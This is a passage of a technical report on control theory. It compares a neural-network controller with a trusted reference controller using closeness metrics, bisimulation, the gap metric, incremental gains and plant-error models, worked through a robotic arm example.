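1. For every time t up to T, there is a time s with |t − s| < τ and |y(t) − ŷ(s)| < ε.
2. The same is true with y and ŷ exchanged.

For systems that switch between modes, such as gears, the two moments must also come after the same number of switches. The steps in the example are (τ, ε)-close for any τ above 0.1 seconds, however small ε is.

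There is usually a trade-off, because a larger τ may allow a smaller ε. For a given τ, the smallest workable ε comes from finding the best match for each moment and then taking the worst of those best matches. (Abbas and colleagues print this formula with the minimum and maximum the wrong way round. As printed, it gives zero for any two outputs that rest at the same value for a short while.)

(τ, ε)-closeness does not require events to happen in the same order. Suppose the reference output rises once from 0 to 0.5 in 0.1 seconds, while the learned output rises, falls back to 0 and rises again in the same 0.1 seconds. Every value in one output appears in the other within 0.1 seconds, so the outputs are (τ, ε)-close for any τ above 0.1 and any ε. A motor would have to work much harder to produce the learned output than the reference output.

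The *Skorokhod metric* does require the same order. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, use it to compare models of control systems. They stretch and compress one output's timeline with a *retiming* r, a continuous function that always increases and so never changes the order of events. The distance is the best result that any retiming can achieve:

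inf over r of max( sup |r(t) − t| , sup |y(t) − ŷ(r(t))| )

The first term is the largest shift in time, and the second is the largest difference in value after the shift. An error of one second counts the same as an error of one radian unless the engineer weights them differently. For the two steps, shifting the jump by 0.1 seconds makes the values match exactly, and any smaller shift leaves a mismatch of 0.5, so the distance is 0.1. For the output with the extra movement, no retiming can reduce the difference in value below 0.25, so this metric detects the extra movement.

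A retiming may leave the timeline unchanged, so the Skorokhod distance is never larger than the peak deviation, as *Fluctuation analysis for a randomly perturbed dynamical system with state-dependent impulse effects* (2026) points out. A proven limit on the peak deviation is therefore also a limit on the Skorokhod distance. A limit on the Skorokhod distance gives one on the peak deviation only if the engineer knows how fast the reference can move. If its speed is at most L and the Skorokhod distance is δ, the peak deviation is at most (1 + L)δ. After a step command of 0.5 radian, the reference arm never moves faster than about 0.55 radian per second, so a perfect copy running 0.1 seconds late deviates by at most 0.055 radian. Allowing for shifts in time therefore matters less for this arm than for a system that switches abruptly.

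The wall argument still works with either of these measures. Every angle the learned arm reaches is within ε of an angle the reference reaches at nearly the same time. If the reference always stays at least 0.1 radian from the wall and ε is 0.05, the learned arm can't touch the wall. But this holds only if the wall stays still. A gate that closes 0.05 seconds after the reference arm passes would hit an arm that is 0.1 seconds late.

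Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that if an output meets a requirement written in a certain temporal logic, any output at a Skorokhod distance below δ from it meets a slightly weaker version. Each limit on values loosens according to how much a change of δ can affect it, and a time limit between two events loosens by 2δ because both events can shift. For example, if the reference arm is between 0.45 and 0.55 radian within 2 seconds of a command, a learned arm at a distance below 0.02 is between 0.43 and 0.57 radian within 2.04 seconds. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* also contains rules for weakening requirements in this way. Deshmukh and colleagues say that their own rules can keep the order of events in the requirement unchanged because the Skorokhod metric preserves that order.

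### Matching states step by step

A condition on single steps can also bound the difference between two systems' outputs over all time. Two systems are *bisimilar* if each can match every move of the other exactly. Real machines almost never do this, so in 2007 Girard and Pappas introduced *approximate bisimulation*, which allows the outputs to differ by up to ε.

The definition uses a list R of pairs of states, one from each system. As *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (2012) describes for systems that move in steps, R must work in both directions. In plain terms, it has to satisfy these conditions:

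1. The outputs of paired states differ by at most ε.
2. Whenever either system moves from a paired state, the other can make a move that leads to another pair in R.

If R pairs every state of each system with a state of the other, the systems are ε-approximately bisimilar. If they start in paired states, they can stay within ε of each other forever, because each step leads to another pair.

A plant with one state shows how this works. Let the reference follow dx̂/dt = −3x̂ + 3d, and let the learned loop follow dx/dt = −3x + 3d + e, where e is an unknown error of magnitude at most 0.06. Let R contain all pairs of states that differ by at most 0.02. When the difference is exactly 0.02, the term −3(x − x̂) shrinks it at a rate of 0.06, and e can at most cancel this. So if the loops start within 0.02 of each other, they stay within 0.02 whatever the command. The keep-close method, by contrast,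 requires them to start in the same state.

The definition must also state whether the two systems receive the same input. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) adds a number μ that limits how far the inputs may differ. Setting μ = 0 gives Girard and Pappas's version, provided the distance between inputs is a true metric, while μ = ∞ leaves the choice of input free. A keep-close analysis of a learned controller needs the version with equal inputs. For example, consider an arm that always goes to twice the commanded angle but otherwise moves like the reference. With free inputs, this arm counts as a perfect match because halving its commands reproduces the reference's motion, even though the two arms move differently when given the same command.

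Deshmukh and colleagues consider approximate bisimulation of limited practical use. For complex models, it is extremely difficult to find a suitable function for measuring the distance between states, or to prove that one exists. The method also requires the full equations of both systems, so it can't compare a model with a physical machine whose equations are unknown. This second objection is less serious when, as in the example, the engineer can prove a limit on the unknown part.

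### Comparing plants by how they behave under feedback

Two plants can behave very differently on their own but almost identically once a controller closes the loop, and the opposite can happen too. The *gap metric* measures the distance between linear plants in a way that accounts for feedback.

The *graph* of a plant is the set of all its input-output pairs (u, y) in which both signals have finite energy. The gap between two plants is the largest distance from a pair with energy norm 1 in either graph to the closest pair in the other. It is always between 0 and 1.

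With a constant input u = 1, the output of the plant dy/dt = u grows forever, while that of dy/dt = u − 0.01y levels off at 100. With the feedback u = d − y and a command d = 1, the two outputs settle about 0.01 apart, at 1 and 0.99.

With a constant input of 1, the plant dy/dt = −y + 100u and a copy whose actuator adds two lags of 0.025 seconds each both approach an output of 100, and their outputs never differ by more than 5. With the feedback u = d − y, the original plant is stable, but the copy oscillates with growing amplitude. The gap between the two plants is at least 0.88.

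A theorem guarantees that the same controller stabilises every plant whose gap from the original is less than a margin b. This margin is the reciprocal of the largest energy gain from disturbances at the plant's input and output to the signals at those same two points. For the feedback u = d − y, b is about 0.71 for both dy/dt = u and dy/dt = −y + 100u. The theorem therefore guarantees stability for the plant at a gap of 0.01 but not for the one at a gap of at least 0.88, and that loop is in fact unstable.

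An engineer can use the gap to check how far a linear plant may differ from its model before the trusted controller no longer stabilizes it. The gap does not give the peak deviation for a particular command, and it does not directly apply to a neural network or to the arm's gravity term, because the definition above is for linear systems.

The table sets out these measures, with κ for the peak-to-peak gain and δ for the Skorokhod distance.

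| Measure | What a proven bound guarantees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gain γ (RISE) | The deviation's energy norm over the whole run is at most γN | Large deviations that last only a short time |
| Energy-to-peak gain σ (SSE) | The deviation never exceeds σN | How small the peak really is under a long command, because the bound keeps growing |
| Peak-to-peak gain κ | The deviation never exceeds κ times the largest command, however long the command lasts | Whether a deviation is brief or permanent |
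| (τ, ε)-closeness | Each output comes within ε of every value of the other, less than τ seconds earlier or later | Extra movements and changes of order within τ seconds, and short delays |
| Skorokhod distance δ | The outputs match in the same order, to within δ in time and value | Short delays that matter when something nearby is also moving |
| Approximate bisimulation | The outputs can stay within ε forever from any paired states | A wrong response to the command, if the two inputs may differ |
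| Gap metric | The same controller stabilises both plants if the gap is below its margin | The size of the deviation for a particular command |

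## Which inputs and plant errors the guarantee covers

The value of γ or σ that an engineer can prove for an arm depends on which commands, starting states and plant errors the engineer allows. For example, two engineers can correctly prove quite different values for the same arm if one allows commands of up to 0.5 radian and the other allows up to 0.9.

### Commands with limited energy, height or speed

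Zenati and Aouf's gains do not cover a step that the operator holds forever, because holding 0.5 radian for T seconds gives an energy norm of 0.5√T, which grows without limit. The bound still covers such a step over any finite time. Neither loop can react to a command before it arrives, so the deviation up to time T is the same whether the operator then holds the command or drops it to zero. Dropping it makes the energy finite, and N² for the arm is then about 0.5T + 0.25. With the earlier hypothetical gain σ = 0.02, the bound σN stays below the 0.1 radian margin to the wall for the first 49 seconds.

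A finite-energy command can have any peak value. A command of 3 radians for one second has an energy norm of 3, the same as 0.5 radian for 36 seconds. Under the trusted formula, the 3-radian command sends the real arm over the top. The arm comes to rest at about 7.07 radians, a full turn plus 0.79 radian, where the formula's torque of 7.07 units balances gravity. The reference arm returns to zero, so the deviation never dies away and has infinite energy. Therefore, no finite γ covers every finite-energy command for this arm.

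Bounds on a network's behaviour often hold only in a region, which gives the engineer another reason to limit the height of the command. For example, *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) assumes known limits on the input to each unit. If a tanh unit's input stays between −1 and 1, its output is between 0.76 and 1 times the input. For inputs between −3 and 3, the lower factor falls to 0.33. A tall command can push a unit past its assumed limits, and the proof then no longer applies. A complete proof has to show that the loop stays in the region rather than assume it.

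*Amplitude-bounded* commands satisfy |d(t)| ≤ 0.5 at every moment. They include the step held forever and commands that keep reversing, and a simple limiter can enforce the bound. The reference arm's angle then stays within 0.5 radian, but the arm can move fairly fast, reaching 1.10 radians per second if the operator holds −0.5 radian and then switches to 0.5.

*Rate-limited* commands change no faster than a stated rate, say 0.1 radian per second. Because the reference is linear, its speed responds to the command's rate of change as its angle responds to the command. If it starts from rest with the command at zero, its speed therefore never exceeds 0.1 radian per second, and the engineer can study the network over a much smaller range of speeds. A rate limit alone isn't enough, because a command rising at this rate still reaches one radian after ten seconds. An engineer would normally limit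 both the command's height and its rate, and feed the limited command to both loops.

### Where the loops start

Zenati and Aouf allow any initial condition as long as both loops share it, but the deviation can still be large. Suppose the real arm starts at rest at 3 radians with a command of zero. The trusted formula applies 3 units of torque upwards, while gravity pulls back with 1.4. The arm goes over the top and again settles at 7.07 radians, while the reference arm returns to zero. A guarantee for this arm must therefore also specify a set of starting states.

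If the engineer knows the starting state only approximately, the bound needs an extra term for the initial mismatch. Suppose the reference starts at rest at zero with a zero command, while the real arm starts 0.01 radian away. N is then zero but the deviation is not, so no bound of the form γN can hold. In the linear model with the trusted formula, an initial error of 0.01 radian adds at most 0.01 radian to the deviation, and an initial speed error of 0.1 radian per second adds at most about 0.012 radian. Both effects fade within a few seconds.

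### Two meanings of a bounded change in the input

Zenati and colleagues say they aim to keep the learned loop close to the reference "when its input changes within a bounded set". In their equations, both loops receive the same command, which can be any command in a set. But the phrase could also describe a test of a single loop, in which the engineer applies two different commands, d and d′, and checks that the two outputs stay close.

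This test of a single loop leads to the *incremental gain*. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, define it for loops that move in steps. A loop has an incremental gain of at most g if, for every pair of finite-energy inputs, every pair of starting states and every number of steps K,

Σ |eₖ − e′ₖ|² ≤ g² Σ |dₖ − d′ₖ|² + χ(x₀, x₀′)

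Both sums run from step 0 to step K, and e is the output of interest. The function χ is nonnegative and equals zero when the starting states are the same, so it accounts for any difference between them.

A loop can have a small incremental gain and still be far from its reference. Suppose gravity's pull is exactly 10θ, and a network applies the trusted formula plus a constant 2.7 units of torque. The constant cancels in the difference between two runs, so the incremental gain is 1, the same as the reference's. But the arm always settles 0.3 radian beyond the reference. With a command of 0.5 radian, the arm would hit the wall at 0.6 radian.

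Conversely, a network can always stay close to the reference and still have no finite incremental gain. Suppose another network applies the trusted formula but adds 0.18d units of torque whenever the command is larger than 0.25 radian in size. On the same arm, the deviation's energy norm is at most 2% of the command's. However, constant commands of 0.2499 and 0.2501 radian lead to angles of 0.2499 and about 0.2551. The outputs differ by 26 times as much as the commands, and this ratio grows without bound as the two commands approach the threshold from opposite sides, so no finite incremental gain exists. A continuous network that rose very steeply near 0.25 would have a finite but very large gain.

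An incremental gain does give some bound on closeness if the two loops agree for one command. For example, if both arms stay at rest when the command is zero, the deviation between them is at most the sum of their movements, and the energy norm of the deviation is at most (g + 1)‖d‖₂. For g = 1, this allows a deviation twice as large as the command, which is too loose to be useful for the arm next to the wall.

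### Computing an incremental gain for deep networks

Wang and colleagues study a loop made up of a linear plant, a network and a plant error. Each unit's activation function must pass through the origin and have a slope between 0 and 1, as tanh does. The plant error can't respond to future inputs, must give zero output for zero input, and must satisfy a quadratic inequality for the difference between any two of its responses. If these conditions hold and a certain matrix inequality has a solution, g is a valid bound, and any two runs without external input converge to each other.

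They don't necessarily converge to a resting point. In a counterexample in the same work, the state follows

xₖ₊₁ = (0.5 + βₖ)xₖ + b

where βₖ alternates between 0.2 and 0.1 and b is the constant output of a very simple network. With b = 1, every run ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. The matrix inequality contains the network's weights but not the constants it adds, so the same certificate holds for b = 1,000, when the state alternates between about 2,760 and 2,930. A reference with b = 0 would go to zero. An incremental certificate of this kind therefore can't detect even an enormous constant offset from the reference.

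Wang and colleagues' main contribution is to make the calculation feasible for large networks. The full matrix inequality grows with the total number of units, so a computer soon runs out of memory. Replacing the network by its *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two inputs, needs less computation but loses information about how the network and plant interact. Wang and colleagues instead split the inequality into a part for the plant and a part for the network, connected by three matrices. They process the network layer by layer, so the size of the final inequality depends on the plant and the last two layers, but not on the depth. They then adjust the connecting matrices in turn for at most ten rounds, a search that can fail even when a certificate exists.

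The table gives the smallest bound on g that each approach found. The one-state and five-state plants use artificial networks with 50 units per layer. The calculations ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

| Loop | Full inequality | Split inequality | Lipschitz constant only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state plant, 20 layers | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One-state plant, 100 layers | Out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
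| One-state plant, 5,000 layers | Out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five-state plant, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five-state plant, 5,000 layers | Out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

In the docking example, a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another. A conventional linear controller provides most of the control, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units adds a correction. Each of the two thrust channels can be up to 5% too strong or too weak. The gain measures the change in position and velocity relative to the thrust disturbance that causes it. Because the gain combines quantities with different units, its value of 1.15 means little by itself, but the comparison between methods is fair. None of these numbers bounds how far the spacecraft strays from the path it would take under the linear controller alone.

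### When the measurements are wrong

So far the network has received the true state. A real sensor adds an error w, so the network computes π(d, x + w). With the trusted formula, an error of 0.1 radian per second in the measured speed changes the torque by 0.4 units, and if the error persists, the arm in the linear model settles 0.044 radian from the reference. The same sensor error would change the torque more if the network had a steeper slope. A faulty sensor can stay wrong for as long as the machine runs, so it makes sense to limit the size of w rather than its energy.

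An early treatment of this problem is by Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*. Their adversary can choose a new error at every time step, forever, as long as its size stays below a limit. They look for a set of limits on all the signals in the loop that the signals can never leave, known as an *invariant set*:

1. Guess a limit on the measurements.
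2. Use a network verification tool to find the largest control action the network can produce for any measurement within that limit.
3. Work out the largest measurement that this action, the sensor error and any plant error could cause together.
4. If the result is within the guessed limit, the guess is correct. Otherwise, increase the guess and try again.

A small example shows why a successful guess is a proof. Let xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 0.1uₜ, starting at zero, with a sensor error of at most 0.1. Suppose the tool shows that |u| ≤ 1 whenever the measurement is within 0.3. As long as the actions stay within this bound, |x| is at most 0.2, so the next measurement is at most 0.3 in size and the next action is also at most 1. The same reasoning applies at every later step. It holds even if the network is discontinuous, so the method also works for controllers that choose from a list of discrete actions.

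The main test was a cart that balances a pole, with errors in the measured pole angle. A traditional method based on the Lipschitz constant certified errors of up to 0.014 degree. With the pole's angle limited to 0.7 degree, the invariant-set method certified errors 5.3 times as large, or about 0.074 degree. The comparison favoured the traditional method, because its Lipschitz constant came from sampling and could have been too low. Both figures are for a linearised model of the cart without plant error. Wang, Weng and Daniel also fitted models to simulated data from the nonlinear cart, treated the estimated fitting error as plant error, and certified almost as large a measurement error after 100 short runs.

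An adversary can move the pole further than random errors of the same size because it can time its errors. Random errors of 0.07 degree moved the pole by at most 0.073 degree over a million steps. A sequence of errors of the same size, designed to excite the loop's resonance, moved it by 0.44 degree.

This method bounds the pole's angle, not its deviation from a reference. If the reference stays within ±0.5 degrees and the learned loop within ±0.7, these limits guarantee only that the two are at most 1.2 degrees apart. A bound on the deviation that covers measurement errors would have to include w in the equation for the deviation.

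Later work has applied the same kind of limit to the control action. In *Robust Tracking Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models under Input Perturbations* (Cheng, Hu and Liu, 2024), a network models the plant, and an unknown but bounded perturbation changes each control action before it reaches that model. The controller replans at every step so that every state the perturbation could cause satisfies the constraints. This differs from certifying a frozen network with a faulty sensor, because the network can magnify a sensor error before it reaches the plant, whereas the size of an action perturbation doesn't depend on the controller.

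### Four kinds of plant error

An engineer rarely knows a plant error exactly, so the proof uses a description that the real error is known to satisfy. Zenati and Aouf work out the case of a *sector-bounded nonlinearity*. If p is the input to the error and q its output, the error lies in the sector [a, b] when

a p² ≤ q p ≤ b p²

The graph of an error in the sector [a, b] lies between two straight lines through the origin with slopes a and b. The arm's gravity error, 10(θ − sin θ), lies in the sector [0, 0.46] while the angle stays within 0.53 radian. This sector also contains many errors that the arm does not have, such as errors that vary over time.

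An incremental gain concerns differences between two runs, so the plant error has to be described by the steepest slope of its curve instead. The slope is 10(1 − cos θ), which reaches 1.37 within 0.53 radian, three times the top of the sector. The same gravity term therefore counts as a larger plant error in an incremental analysis than in a comparison with the reference.

*Unmodelled dynamics* are parts of the plant that have their own memory, such as a bending arm or a motor that responds slowly. Suppose the motor's torque approaches the requested value with a time constant of 0.02 seconds. For a request that oscillates at 3 radians per second, the error is about 6% of the requested torque. At 100 radians per second it is 89%, and it approaches 100% at even higher frequencies. If the engineer uses one error limit for all frequencies, that limit has to be 100%, which also allows for a motor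 that never responds. A limit that depends on frequency excludes that motor and can lead to a much tighter bound.

A *delay* of h seconds can similarly be described as an error equal to the delayed signal minus the original. For an oscillation at frequency ω, the error's amplitude is 2|sin(ωh/2)| times the signal's. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, that is 15% at 3 radians per second but 200% at about 63 radians per second. Zenati and Aouf say their method can also handle delays that change over time at a limited rate.

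*Uncertain parameters* are numbers in the plant's equations that the engineer knows only within a range. Zhang and Xu's examples include worn tyres, aerodynamic coefficients and the stiffness of robot joints. They let each entry of the matrices A and B lie anywhere between a lower and an upper limit. Their main stability test checks only the extreme combinations, in which every entry is at one of its limits. This is enough because their condition is linear in the matrices, and every matrix in the range is a weighted average of the extreme ones.

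With n states and m control actions, there can be 2^(n(n+m)) combinations. This gives 64 for the arm, but about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for a lander with six states and three controls, if every entry is uncertain. Zhang and Xu therefore also derive three conditions that don't require listing the combinations, although these may fail to certify a loop that the full test would certify.

Separate ranges for each entry can also include plants that do not exist. A larger moment of inertia reduces the effects of friction and torque on the arm's acceleration by the same factor. With separate ranges, the proof must cover an arm on which friction has its weakest effect and torque its strongest. Zhang and Xu's proof also covers parameters that change at every step, even if the engineer only wanted to allow for a load that is unknown but constant.

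### The price of a larger set

Covering more commands and plant errors makes a guarantee stronger, but its bound stays the same or grows, because the worst case in a larger set is at least as bad.

The arm under the trusted formula makes this easy to calculate. The plant error acts on the deviation through a linear system with an energy gain of 1/9. If the error lies in the sector [0, k], its energy norm is at most k times that of the real angle θ. The real angle is the reference angle plus the deviation, so

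‖z‖₂ ≤ (k/9)(‖θ̂‖₂ + ‖z‖₂)

and for k < 9, solving for the deviation gives ‖z‖₂ ≤ k/(9 − k) · ‖θ̂‖₂. The table shows the result for finite-energy commands of limited height, when both arms start from rest.

| Largest command (radians) | Limit on the real angle (radians) | Top of the sector, k | Bound on ‖z‖₂ / ‖θ̂‖₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.054 |
| 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.59 | 0.21 |
| 0.94 | 1.50 | 3.35 | 0.59 |

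Raising the limit on the command from 0.82 to 0.94 radian nearly triples the bound. At an angle of 2.85 radians, k reaches 9 and the bound becomes infinite. This is also the angle beyond which the real arm, released at rest with a zero command, goes over the top instead of returning, so the bound fails here for a physical reason.

An engineer can keep several of these bounds for the same arm. If a limiter holds the command within 0.5 radian, the bound of 0.054 applies. If an operator needs commands of up to 0.8 radian, the engineer can raise the limit and use the bound of 0.21, after checking that the larger deviation is acceptable.

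## From an error in the controller to an error in the loop

The bounds for the arm so far assumed that the trusted formula was in control, so only the plant error caused deviation. A trained network adds an imitation error. How far this error can move the plant depends partly on its size and partly on how the network responds once the two loops begin to separate.

### Splitting the difference between the controllers

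The equation derived earlier for the state difference ζ, dζ/dt = Aζ + Bμ + B̃δ, contains the term μ = π(d, x) − π*(d, x̂). This term is awkward because it compares two different controllers at two different states. Zenati and Aouf add and subtract π(d, x̂), the action that the network would take at the reference state:

μ = [π(d, x̂) − π*(d, x̂)] + [π(d, x) − π(d, x̂)]

The left bracket compares the two controllers at the same state, so it is the imitation error α(d, x̂). The right bracket compares the network with itself at two states. It equals Λζ, where Λ is the network slope somewhere between x̂ and x, in a sense made precise below. Putting both into the equation gives

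dζ/dt = (A + BΛ)ζ + Bα + B̃δ

The imitation error and the plant error make the loops deviate from each other, and the matrix A + BΛ determines whether that deviation shrinks or grows. The engineer can calculate α before connecting the network to the plant, because α depends only on the command and the reference state.

Network B from the beginning of the report shows why the slope matters. Its imitation error is zero when the reference arm hangs at rest with a zero command, but its slope makes any small deviation grow.

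There is another way to split μ, which is to add and subtract π*(d, x). If the trusted controller is linear with a state gain K, this gives

dζ/dt = (A + BK)ζ + Bα(d, x) + B̃δ

The matrix A + BK belongs to the reference model, so the engineer already knows it is stable and doesn't need the network's slope. But the imitation error now has to be small at the learned loop's state x, which nobody knows in advance. So the engineer would have to check the network at every state the learned loop might reach, including states the reference never visits.

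### A one-state example

Consider a plant with a single state, dx/dt = x + u, which moves away from zero without control. The trusted controller is π* = −3x + 2d, so the reference model follows dx̂/dt = −2x̂ + 2d. Suppose the command d stays within ±1 and both loops start from the same state, also within ±1. The reference state stays within ±1 because its rate of change is −2 + 2d at x̂ = 1, which is never positive, and 2 + 2d at x̂ = −1, which is never negative.

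Suppose also that the engineer has established two facts about the network:

1. The imitation error is at most 0.1 in size for every command and reference state within ±1.
2. The network slope is between −3.5 and −2.5 for every such command and every x within ±1.25.

Without plant error, the deviation follows dζ/dt = (1 + Λ)ζ + α, where 1 + Λ is between −2.5 and −1.5. At ζ = 0.1/1.5 ≈ 0.067, the slope term pulls the deviation back at a rate of at least 0.1, and the imitation error can push it outwards at most at 0.1, so the deviation can't exceed 0.067. This bound on the peak holds for as long as the loops run, for any command within its limits.

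The split also limits the difference between the two control actions to 0.1 + 3.5 × 0.067, or about 0.33. This limit matters if the motor is the weak point.

Measuring the imitation error at the learned state gives a slightly tighter bound here, but it requires checking the error over a wider range of states. If the error is at most 0.1 for every x within ±1.25, the reference's restoring rate of 2 limits the deviation to 0.05.

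The engineer has to establish both facts about the network. Testing the imitation error on a grid of reference states doesn't measure it between grid points, but a slope bound can limit it there. The trusted slope is −3, so α changes by at most 0.5 per unit of x̂. With grid points 0.02 apart, the error between neighbouring points exceeds the larger of their two errors by at most 0.005. The engineer also needs a similar limit for changes in the command.

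Suppose a network has two tanh units, and the products of their input and output weights are 2 and −5. Its slope is 2p − 5q, where p and q are the slopes of the two tanh curves. Each is between 0 and 1, so the network's slope is between −5 and 2. A slope of 2 would make the loops diverge, so this range is useless here. If the inputs to both units stay within ±0.48, however, p and q are at least 0.8, and the network's slope is between −3.4 and −2. An imitation error of 0.1 can then cause a deviation of at most 0.1. Zenati and colleagues describe the network similarly, by a lower and an upper limit on each partial derivative.

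### Adding a plant error without arguing in a circle

Now let the plant be dx/dt = x + u + δ, where δ can be anything up to 0.2|x| in size. Since |x| is at most |x̂| + |ζ|, and |x̂| is at most 1, the plant error is at most 0.2 + 0.2|ζ|. The size of the deviation therefore satisfies

d|ζ|/dt ≤ −1.5|ζ| + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2|ζ| = −1.3|ζ| + 0.3

and can't exceed 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.231. The plant error raises the bound in two ways: it adds to the push, from 0.1 to 0.3, and it weakens the pull, from 1.5 to 1.3.

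This calculation seems circular. It proves that x stays within ±1.231 by using a slope range that the engineer has checked only for x within ±1.25. If x could leave the checked range, the slope might be different there and the proof would fail.

A *first-exit argument* removes the circularity. Suppose x leaves the range. It starts within ±1 and moves continuously, so there is a first moment T at which |x| = 1.25. Until T the state is inside the range, so the slope limits apply and the deviation stays within 0.231. At T, |x| is therefore at most 1.231, which contradicts |x| = 1.25. Hence x never leaves the range.

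The argument works only if the starting state is strictly inside the checked range and the calculated bound also fits inside it. With a plant error of up to 0.22|x|, the bound is 0.32/1.28 = 0.25, which only just fits. With an error of up to 0.25|x|, the bound is 0.28, and x might reach 1.28, where nobody has checked the slope. The loop may still behave well, but the proof no longer applies. The engineer can check the slope over a wider range and recalculate the bound, though the wider range may contain weaker slopes, which would raise it.

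### The same imitation error with a weaker response

If there is again no plant error, but the slope can be as weak as −1.05 anywhere, the restoring rate falls from 1.5 to 0.05. An imitation error of 0.1 then permits a deviation of 0.1/0.05 = 2, thirty times as large as before.

A simple network reaches this figure:

π(d, x) = −3x + 2d + 0.1 + 1.95 · max(0, x − 1)

The last term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's action is 0.1 above the trusted one for every x up to 1, and its slope in x is −1.05 beyond that. Suppose both loops start at zero and the operator holds the command at 1. The reference loop approaches 1 and stays there. The learned loop passes 1 after about 1.5 seconds and keeps rising slowly, because almost nothing counteracts the extra 0.1. It reaches 2 after about 15 seconds and settles at 3.

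Changing 1.95 to 2.1 makes the slope beyond 1 equal to −0.9, and the state of the learned loop then doubles about every seven seconds instead of settling. Both networks have the same imitation error, 0.1, at every command and reference state in the stated set. Tests restricted to those states therefore cannot distinguish the two networks from each other or from a harmless network that adds 0.1 everywhere.

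Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, trained networks to imitate optimal controllers for a high-dimensional system that is unstable without control. In simulations, a surprisingly large fraction of the networks failed to stabilise the system despite good test accuracy. In one run, the network-controlled system closely followed the optimal trajectory until about time 15 and then became unstable.

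### Several states and a changing slope

With one state, the weakest slope in the range gives the worst case. With several states it may not, even if every slope in the range would give a stable loop if held constant, because Λ changes as the two loops move.

For example, take the linear model of the arm and a network whose slope is 1.8 with respect to speed and between 1 and 9 with respect to angle. Without further errors, the deviation z in the angle follows

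d²z/dt² = −kz − 0.2 dz/dt

where k is between 1 and 9. For any fixed k, the deviation oscillates and dies away. But suppose k is 9 whenever the deviation is shrinking and 1 whenever it is growing. The strong pull builds up speed on the way in, and the weak pull lets the arm travel further on the way out. The deviation then grows by a factor of about 2.5 every two seconds.

A particular network may never produce this pattern, but a proof that uses only the range of the slope has to allow for it. The proof must therefore cover every way the slope can change over time, and checking that A + BΛ is stable for each Λ separately is not enough.

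### Where the slope comes from

The deviation equation relies on replacing π(d, x) − π(d, x̂) with Λζ. Zenati and Aouf justify this in the 2026 article with a mean-value theorem, according to which the network's slope at some point c on the line from x̂ to x, multiplied by ζ, exactly equals the difference in action. This is a standard result for a single output, but they state it for functions with several outputs, for which it is false.

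Suppose, for example, that a controller has one state and two outputs, π(x) = (cos x, sin x). The outputs at x̂ = 0 and x = 2π are identical, so their difference is zero. The slope at any point c is (−sin c, cos c), which has length 1. Multiplying it by the state difference of 2π gives a vector of length 2π, so no c makes this product equal the output difference.

This gap affects the lander, which has three control outputs, but not the arm, which has a single torque. Zenati and colleagues avoid the mistake in their 2023 preprint by choosing a separate point for each output. On the circle, c = π works for the cosine and c = π/2 for the sine. The rows of Λ then come from different points, so Λ may not be the network's slope at any one state.

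Another repair uses an average in place of a single point. As ν goes from 0 to 1, the state x̂ + νζ moves along the line from x̂ to x, and by the chain rule the action changes at the rate ∇ₓπ(d, x̂ + νζ)ζ. Integrating this rate gives

π(d, x) − π(d, x̂) = Λζ, with Λ = ∫₀¹ ∇ₓπ(d, x̂ + νζ) dν

This holds for any number of outputs. For the circle, the average slope over a full turn is zero, as it should be.

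This repair usually leaves the bound unchanged. If every entry of the slope matrix lies between a lower and an upper limit at every point on the line, the entries of the average lie between the same limits, so a bound computed from those limits still holds. It would not hold if the engineer had described the slopes by a set with a hole in it. On the circle, for example, every slope has length 1 but the average has length 0. The line from x̂ to x must also stay inside the region where the engineer checked the slope. It always does if the region is an interval or a box, but it may not if the region bends around an obstacle.

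The averaged slope also avoids jumps when the network is smooth and its inputs change continuously. The main theorems in both versions of the work let the slope vary with a parameter that moves smoothly and at a limited rate. In the 2026 article, this parameter includes the point c, which may jump because a suitable c can disappear in one place and reappear in another as x and x̂ move.

### Zero input and nonzero action

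Zenati and Aouf go one step further and separate the imitation error into a linear part and a remainder:

α(d, x̂) = (∂α/∂x̂)x̂ + (∂α/∂d)d + ε

Both derivatives are evaluated at the origin. The linear part is known exactly, so it can go directly into the equations, and only ε has to be treated as an unknown error. The controller is assumed to take no action when the command and the state are both zero, so α(0, 0) = 0 and the formula has no constant term.

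The trusted formula gives zero action when all its inputs are zero, but a network with biases generally does not. With zero input, a single tanh unit with a bias of 0.1 and an output weight of 1 produces about 0.0997. If the network controlling the one-state plant has a constant error of 0.1, a zero command leaves the reference at rest, while the learned loop settles between 0.04 and 0.067 away from it. The denominator of the energy gain is then zero, so no finite γ can bound the gain, however small the offset.

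Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues remove such an offset by construction. They add a conventional linear controller to the network and subtract the network's output at the goal state, so the network contributes N(x) − N(x_f), where N is the network and x_f is the goal. This guarantees that the goal is a resting point of the loop, but not that it is stable. For a network that also receives a command, the equivalent step is to subtract its output at d = 0 and x = 0. This changes only the final bias, but the certificate then applies to the corrected network, not to the network as trained.

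An engineer who does not want to modify the network can use a peak bound. The one-state calculation requires only |α| ≤ 0.1, so it still holds when α is nonzero at the origin, for example when α is a constant offset of magnitude up to 0.1.

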